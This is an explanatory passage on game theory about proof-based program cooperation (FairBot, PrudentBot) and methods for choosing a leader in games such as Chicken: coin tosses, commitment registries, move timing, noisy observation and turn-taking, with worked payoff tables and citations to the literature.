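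### FairBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use proofs instead of simulations. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as FairBot's axioms prove only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

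Two FairBots cooperate with each other, avoiding the endless loop that two copiers face. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The programs' logic can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each program finds that proof and cooperates. Oesterheld told Filan that Andrew Critch later showed this still works if each program checks proofs only up to some large enough length, even if the two lengths differ.

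One can trace this result step by step using provability logic. At level 0, every statement counts as provable. At each later level, a statement counts as provable if it was true at all the lower levels. A program's actual move is the one it settles on as the levels increase.

| Level | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against a defector | Reversed program against its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
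| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| 2 and above | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

These levels resemble the earlier rounds that Demski suggested agents could find in a game they play only once. On this reading, FairBot cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating only if the other player has cooperated in every round so far. It is less forgiving than tit for tat, which responds only to the other player's previous move.

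The reversed program in the last column defects if it can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of it defect against each other because defection is their first move, even though the program looks as fair as FairBot. Oesterheld made the same point to Filan without using levels, saying that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic, so two copies will both do whatever they first try to prove.

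The levels also help explain why a program may need a stronger logic to prove how FairBot behaves. A related program, PrudentBot, is designed to avoid cooperating with unconditional cooperators. Before it cooperates, it also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a defector. FairBot defects against a defector from level 1 onwards but not at level 0, so Peano arithmetic alone can't prove that it would. PrudentBot therefore adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which rules out level 0.

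Proof-based programs can also cooperate with Oesterheld's. Suppose a program looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Oesterheld's program either cooperates immediately or copies its opponent's move, so the proof is easy to find. The first program then cooperates, and so does Oesterheld's. Simulation is often more practical, though, since it may be impossible to prove much about a program such as a large neural network.

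### Order between games

Dependence can also determine the order of whole games. Suppose Ann and Ben play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each can pay $100 to give the other $200, so each gains $100 if both pay. They then play an Ultimatum game over $1,000. A coin toss decides who proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing.

Ben would gain an extra $100 by defecting in the first game, but Ann can make the split in the second game depend on what he did. If he cooperated, she offers or demands $500 for each of them. If he defected while she cooperated, she insists on $700, which makes up for the $200 she lost, and rejects lower offers often enough that Ben doesn't gain by making them. Defecting would then leave Ben with $200 + $300 = $500, while cooperating gets him $100 + $500 = $600. Ben can adopt the same policy towards Ann, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

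This works only if the pot in the second game is large enough. With a pot of S dollars, Ben can lose at most his half, S/2. If the pot is below $200, this is less than the $100 he gains by defecting, so Ann can't deter him. If it is between $200 and $400, she can deter him, but she can't fully recover her loss if he defects anyway.

A game can come first in logical time even if it is never played. Suppose Ann and Ben submit programs before someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. On tails, they play the Ultimatum game and can read each other's code. If the coin lands tails, Ann's program can work out what Ben's would have done on heads and adjust its demand, so the heads game comes before the tails game in logical time.

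| Ben's program on heads | Ann's demand on tails | Ann's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | $500 | $300 | $300 |
| Defects | $700 | $300 | $250 |

The table assumes that Ann's program cooperates on heads and that Ben's program accepts her demand on tails. As in counterfactual mugging, Ben does badly if his program is updateful. Once it observes heads, it rules out the Ultimatum game, so it defects and gains an extra $100. Ann's program can predict this on tails, and Ben's average falls by $50. His move on heads comes before her demand, but she is the leader if he chooses his program in response to her policy.

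The coin's bias matters as well as the size of the pot. If heads has probability h, Ann must demand an extra 200h/(1 − h) dollars on tails to be fully compensated. She can't take more than the whole $1,000, so this is possible only if h is at most five sevenths. She can still deter Ben from defecting until h reaches five sixths, where his expected gain from defecting, 100h, equals his largest expected loss, 500(1 − h). Above five sixths, tails is too unlikely for her actions there to affect his choice on heads.

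If the programs can read each other's code whether the coin lands heads or tails, Ben's program can also make its move on heads depend on what Ann's would demand on tails. The move in each game then depends on the move in the other, and neither game comes first.

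## Choosing a leader by coin, clock or refusal

Ann and Ben, two drivers in a game of Chicken, each want to lead because the leader gets 5 and the follower gets −1. They also want to avoid a crash, in which each loses 100. Both would benefit from a way to choose the leader or to remove the incentive to compete for the lead.

### Tossing for the lead

If the drivers toss a fair coin, and the winner goes straight while the loser swerves, each gets an average payoff of 2, compared with about −0.05 in the randomised equilibrium.

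The loser needs no special resolve to swerve. If Ben loses and thinks Ann will go straight with probability q, his expected payoff is −q from swerving and 5 − 105q from going straight, so he swerves if q is above 5/104, or about 4.8 per cent. Ann expects him to swerve, so she goes straight and gets 5 instead of 0. The toss gives them a correlated equilibrium, in which neither gains by disobeying a shared signal. A coin toss alone can't support every kind of leadership. In the Conitzer–Sandholm game, the row player leads by playing Down, which is worse for her than Up whatever the column player does, so she would also need a binding commitment.

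The winner must also refuse to give in afterwards. Suppose Ben loses the toss and then tears out his steering wheel. If Ann would swerve on seeing this, Ben still leads despite losing the toss.

A driver who already leads has no reason to toss a coin. If Ben will adapt to her, Ann gets 5 by going straight and only 2 on average by tossing. But if Ben has bound himself to obey the coin, she averages −47.5 by ignoring it, because they crash whenever he wins the toss.

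The coin doesn't have to be fair. If Ann wins with probability w, her expected payoff is 6w − 1 and Ben's is 5 − 6w. Obeying the coin is an equilibrium for every w from 0 to 1, so Ann and Ben could argue about w just as the traveller and his driver could argue about the price of a rescue. One half is the obvious choice here because the payoffs are symmetric, but in many games they aren't.

Both drivers also have to see the same coin. If each tosses their own and goes straight on heads, they crash a quarter of the time and average −24. Drivers who can't communicate could use a digit of π, provided neither can calculate it before they agree to use it. Otherwise, a driver with more computing power could propose a digit that it already knows will make it the winner.

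### Commitments that can come back

Drivers can also crash because they learn of each other's commitments too late. Ann binds herself to go straight, and Ben does the same a second later, before he hears that she has. A proposal called the boomerang protocol lets him back out. Players register their commitments with a shared system that records the time, such as a blockchain or an international body. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, say one minute, and its owner can withdraw it until then.

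Before a commitment freezes, its owner sends the system a final decision to keep or withdraw it, scrambled so that nobody can read it until after the freeze. A player can make this decision depend on someone else's only if the other commitment freezes earlier. Ann registered first, so Ben can send "withdraw mine if Ann keeps hers", but Ann can't make her decision depend on his.

If Ann keeps her commitment, this instruction gets Ben −1 instead of −100. If she withdraws and swerves, he still goes straight and gets 5. Insisting on going straight therefore helps him only if it influences Ann, and the scrambling is meant to prevent that influence. Anyone who learns a final decision before the freeze can also cancel the commitment, so if Ben tells Ann that he will go straight regardless, she can stop him.

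A further rule lets Ben bargain by registering a later offer that Ann can make her decision depend on. In the proposal's example, a driver who wins gains 10 and one who swerves loses 20 because the shrubbery ruins his paintwork. Ben offers that if Ann stops, he will stop too, declare her the tougher driver and pay her 1. She then gets 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20. This deal requires an option that isn't in the Chicken table, where the drivers' combined payoff is already highest when exactly one of them swerves.

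One critic objected that the right to withdraw adds nothing, because Ben could always have chosen to swerve, and that Ann would prefer a commitment she couldn't withdraw. A defender replied that Ann loses nothing, because her commitment freezes first and she can keep it. The critic is right that whoever freezes first still leads under the protocol, but the protocol greatly reduces the loss from coming second by accident.

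In the earlier model, a driver did better to wait if the other was more than 2.9 per cent likely to bind itself blindly. Under the protocol, two drivers who both bind themselves don't crash, and if each is equally likely to have registered first, each averages 2. A driver now does better to bind itself whatever the other does, averaging 2 instead of getting −1 if the other binds itself, and getting 5 instead of 2 if the other waits. Both drivers still race to register, but the slower one only has to give way.

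Ann could evade the protocol by binding herself outside the system, so its designers would have to penalize outside commitments or make them hard to believe. Ben could also evade it, by announcing his decision publicly and paying a reliable proxy to submit it for him.

Prediction is a more serious problem, because the registry only orders the drivers' messages, and drivers who can predict each other respond to policies instead. Scrambling hides Ben's message but not his source code. If Ann can predict from the code that he will keep his commitment whatever she does, her best response is to withdraw hers, and he leads even though his commitment freezes second.

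### Choosing when to move

Economists have studied what order of moves firms would choose for themselves. In a 1990 model by Hamilton and Slutsky, two firms each announce whether they will act in the first or second period, and must then do so. If they choose the same period, they act simultaneously. One can predict their announcements by comparing the profit each firm would earn under each order.

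The table does this for two simple markets and for Chicken. In the quantity market, the price is 12 minus the firms' total output. In the price market, each firm sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. Neither market has production costs. For simultaneous Chicken, the table assumes the drivers randomise.

| Game | Each player, moving simultaneously | Leader | Follower |
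|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity market | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| Price market | 32 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Chicken | −0.05 | 5 | −1 |

In the quantity market, a firm does better to act early whatever its rival announces, because it gets 16 instead of 9 if the rival is early and 18 instead of 16 if the rival is late. So both act early, and neither leads. Ann and Ben would both choose to move early for the same reason, which would put them back in simultaneous Chicken. *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2005) tested the model in an experiment. Theory predicted that both firms would produce in the first period, but a substantial proportion of subjects chose the second.

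In the price market, both firms prefer that one moves first, whichever it is, to moving simultaneously, but each would rather follow. The leader sets a higher price than it would in simultaneous play, and the follower can undercut it.

Economists have looked for general conditions that predict the order of moves. Amir's counterexample in *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games* (1995) shows that each player's payoff must consistently rise or fall with the other's action, even when each player's best response already does. *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (2010) extends the model to games such as contests, where best responses can rise and then fall. Assuming that each order has a single equilibrium, it finds that whether players gain by moving first or have a reason to move second depends only on how each player's action affects the other's payoff.

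For games with two actions each, Hamilton and Slutsky later found a simpler condition. Suppose only one player has an action that is best whatever the other does. Letting the players choose when to move then changes their payoffs only if some pair of actions is better for both than simultaneous play. An example from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games*, meets this condition:

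| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

The row player always prefers Bottom, so in simultaneous play the column player picks Right and each gets 20. If the column player leads, he also picks Right, because Left would get him nothing. But if the row player leads, she can commit to Top, and he answers with Left, so each gets 40. Both players therefore prefer that she lead.

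In Hamilton and Slutsky's other 1990 model, each firm either acts in the first period, without announcing its timing beforehand, or waits and sees what its rival did. The game has three equilibria without randomisation. Either firm can lead while the other waits, or both can act in the first period. The equilibrium in which both act in the first period requires a firm to use a strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Excluding it leaves the two equilibria with a leader. The game is a simple version of the commitment race, and the model doesn't determine which firm wins.

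### The slower player leads

So far each player has moved once. When players keep adjusting to each other, their relative speeds can determine who leads. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker that uses a statistical model to judge people who change their behaviour to get a better result, such as spammers who rewrite their emails to get past a filter.

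If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can work out how to beat it, so its owner leads and should choose a filter that will still work after they have adapted. If the owner instead retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails only once a week, the filter adapts to each new email long before they change it again. The spammers then lead and should choose emails that will do well against the retrained filter. Zrnic and colleagues prove that with a large enough difference in speed and suitable learning methods, play approaches the Stackelberg outcome with the slower player leading.

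Ride-hailing drivers, for example, have sometimes logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on. The algorithm's quick reaction gave the drivers the lead.

Both sides can prefer the same order. In one of the paper's examples, the decision-maker predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people can shift their measured characteristics by a distance of up to B to raise their predicted outcome. Suppose B is 2 and the vector of true coefficients has length 1.

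| | Decision-maker leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker's avoidable loss | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| People's gain in predicted outcome | 0.40 | 0.50 |

When people follow, they shift by the full distance of 2, so the decision-maker protects itself in advance by giving their characteristics little weight. When people lead, they shift by only 1 because they know a larger shift would make the decision-maker reduce the weights. The decision-maker can then use larger weights, which benefits both sides. If B is 1 or less, both orders give the same result.

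In Chicken, if Ben reconsiders every second and Ann only once an hour, he will swerve whenever she is set to go straight, and she gets 5. Each driver therefore wants to be slower than the other. Zrnic and colleagues avoid this contest by fixing one side's speed and letting only the decision-maker choose its own.

### Giving way slightly less often

Instead of agreeing on a leader, a driver can remove the advantage of leading. Yudkowsky proposed refusing unfair demands often enough that the person making them gains nothing. In Chicken, suppose Ben thinks the fair result is the coin toss, which is worth 2 to each driver. If Ann commits to going straight and Ben swerves with probability s, she gets 5s − 100(1 − s) = 105s − 100 on average. This is less than 2 when s is below 102/105, or about 97.1 per cent, so if Ben swerves slightly less often than that, Ann would do better to accept the toss.

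If she commits anyway, Ben averages 99s − 100, or about −3.8, under this policy. That is worse than the −1 he would get by always swerving, but far better than the −100 he would get by never swerving. If the policy deters her from committing, he avoids this loss.

It works only if Ann can't predict how his randomisation will turn out. If she can, she commits whenever he is going to swerve and offers the toss otherwise, so they never crash and she averages about 4.9.

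The drivers may also disagree about what is fair. To see how much such disagreement can waste, suppose Ann proposes how to divide $10 with Ben, who thinks each should get $5. If she offers him $4, he accepts with probability just under 5/6, so that she averages just under $5. If she offers $1, he accepts with probability just under 5/9, which again keeps her average just under $5. Ann may sincerely think her offers are fair, but Ben's refusals waste about a sixth of the money on average when she offers $4 and about 44 per cent when she offers $1.

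A refusal also has to be final. If Ann can offer an even split whenever Ben turns down $1, she averages about $7.22 by starting with the unfair offer. Ben could prevent this by refusing all later offers, but then he would also refuse offers that had improved for honest reasons, such as new information about what the deal is worth. This problem doesn't arise in Chicken, because a crash is final.

As with fair demands in general, occasional refusal deters Ann only if she chooses her policy in response to Ben's. If she has already committed to going straight whatever he does, his refusals only cause crashes.

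The same is true of genuine rocks, which can't respond at all. Suppose again that a fraction g of opponents are genuine rocks and the rest would imitate one only if they gained by it. With his policy of occasional refusal, Ben averages −3.8 against the rocks and 2 against everyone else, or about 2 − 5.8g overall. This is better than the −1 he gets by always swerving if g is below about 51 per cent, compared with a limit of one in 34 for a driver who never gives in. The policy still assumes that the drivers who aren't rocks respond to it.

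### A leader nobody can see clearly

All of these methods require players to see or predict something about each other. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) makes this assumption explicit for security games, in which a defender chooses how to guard several targets and an attacker chooses how to respond. Theorists usually treat the defender as the leader because the attacker can watch her repeatedly and learn how often she takes each action. If he couldn't, a Nash or correlated equilibrium would arguably be more natural. Conitzer proposes solutions for cases where the attacker can observe only some aspects of the defender's actions.

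Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concludes that even slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example. In it, the leader picks the row, S is the action the leader would like to commit to, and C is the action both players choose in simultaneous play.

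| | S | C |
|---|---|---|
| S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

When the follower observes the leader's move perfectly, the leader plays S, the follower copies it, and the leader gets 5 instead of 4. Now suppose the follower sees the wrong action 1 per cent of the time. If he is certain that the leader plays S, he will dismiss an observation of C as an error and play S anyway. But then the leader can switch to C and get 6. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, both play C and the follower ignores what he sees.

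Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that the conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. When the noise is small, there is always a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. In Bagwell's example with 1 per cent noise, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. Because she sometimes plays C, a signal of C is equally likely to be genuine or an error, so the follower is willing to respond to it. He plays S whenever he sees S and about 49 per cent of the time when he sees C. The leader then averages about 4.99. According to Turocy, an equilibrium of this kind exists if the signal is at least 75 per cent accurate.

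Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions with a similar game. They assigned 20 leaders and 20 followers to each level of noise and had them play five rounds against different opponents. With 1 per cent noise, the number of leaders choosing S rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10 per cent noise, it rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's prediction was fairly accurate at first under the heavier noise, but play moved towards the Stackelberg outcome as the subjects gained experience.

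Later theoretical results are mixed. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that in typical games with any number of players, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game remains approximately achievable with a little noise. (An outcome is subgame-perfect if the players' strategies are in equilibrium from every point in the game onwards.) But *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) finds that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader leads to the same payoffs as if nobody could observe her, because a follower who is sure what he would see has no reason to pay to look.

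Noise affects Chicken differently. Ann can still lead by moving first, but this is no longer guaranteed, because the outcome depends on what the drivers already expect. If Ben is certain that Ann will go straight, he swerves whatever he sees, and she still wants to go straight. If he is certain that she will swerve, he dismisses any sign that she is going straight as an error and goes straight himself, so she has to swerve.

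This is also a problem for the traveller in the desert. If his driver is certain that he will pay, she'll ignore a dishonest look on his face, so he could keep his money. Bagwell's argument assumes, as Nash equilibrium does, that her expectation would stay the same if his policy changed. But if she formed it by predicting his reasoning, it would change with his policy, and he would still have a reason to pay. His lead is therefore safer if she works out his policy than if she relies on what travellers usually do.

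### Taking turns

If Ann and Ben meet repeatedly, they can take turns going straight. Each then averages 2, as with the coin. The driver due to swerve gains nothing by seeing the other's move first, because that driver already knows the other will go straight.

LaPorte, Pracher and Pal (2026) study when an equilibrium of a repeated game survives this kind of change in *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity*. They start with two players who move simultaneously in every round, then let one see the other's move before choosing. An equilibrium is "leader–follower stable" if neither player could gain from this information while the other's policy stays the same. If both policies are deterministic, the information is useless, because a player can already work out the other's move from earlier rounds. An equilibrium can fail to be stable when policies randomise after someone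 deviates.

LaPorte and colleagues focus on policies that respond only to the previous round, in games with two actions. Testing a pair of such policies requires considering only four ways of using the extra information: always cooperating, always defecting, copying the other's current move, or doing the opposite. They prove that every equilibrium of the main types they study is stable, including constant cooperation, constant defection and taking turns. In these equilibria, it makes no difference which player moves first in each round.

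Longer memories can change this. In one example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 2.5. Each player cooperates if nobody has defected in the last two rounds, and otherwise cooperates with probability close to 3/7. Against a player who is randomising in this way, an ordinary opponent averages about 2.7 whatever they do, which is less than the 3 from continued cooperation, so they have no reason to defect first. But an opponent who sees each move before choosing can defect to start the randomising and then always do the opposite of the other player, for an average of about 3.6, so the equilibrium fails once one player leads.

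LaPorte and colleagues also simulated populations whose members learned by imitation and occasional experiment. In a game where players can give up some of their own payoff to benefit each other, cooperation was highest when all moves were simultaneous and fell as more rounds had a leader. Players may therefore not learn to reach cooperative equilibria in games with a leader, even when such equilibria exist.

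Leader–follower stability holds each player's policy fixed, so it doesn't cover a driver who stops taking turns in the hope that the other will adapt. If Ann goes straight every time, Ben must either accept −1 in every round or crash to defend his turns to go straight.

They also have to decide who goes straight first, although this matters much less than who leads in a single game. If each round counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the driver who goes straight first averages about 2.015 and the other about 1.985. The difference is about 0.03, compared with 6 when they play only once.

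### Choosing the rule

Ann and Ben now have several rules for choosing a leader, and choosing among those rules is itself a game. Suppose Ann registers commitments faster than Ben. She prefers the registry, which gives her 5 and him −1, and he prefers the coin, which gives each of them 2. Each may want to insist on a rule before the other does. If they adopt another rule to choose between these two, they can disagree about that rule too.

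Whether insisting works depends on what happens if they can't agree. If they would fall back on the randomised equilibrium, Ben expects −0.05 by holding out for the coin and −1 by accepting the registry. So he holds out, and Ann does better by accepting the coin. But if failing to agree means a crash, Ben would rather accept the registry than get −100, and Ann would rather accept the coin than crash. Whoever insists first gets their preferred rule, so they are again racing to commit.

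An outside party can end the regress by imposing an order. Liu and colleagues train a higher-level policy that chooses the order in which agents act, based on the current state of the game, and report that it does better than rival methods on simulated robot control. But it is easier to impose an order on agents that one designer is training to work together than on independent drivers, who would first have to agree on who should impose it.

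Players may also find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour, which is a reason to adopt something like the boomerang protocol early. If Ann and Ben each think they have an even chance of being faster, the registry is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × (−1) = 2 to each of them, the same as the coin, so neither has a reason to fight over which they use.

The drivers are no longer indifferent if they form opinions about who is faster. A driver who gives themselves a 60 per cent chance of being faster expects 2.6 from the registry. If both are this confident, both choose the registry, although their expectations can't both be right. If they agree that Ann is 60 per cent likely to be faster, she expects 2.6 from the registry and Ben expects 1.4, so she wants the registry and he wants the coin.
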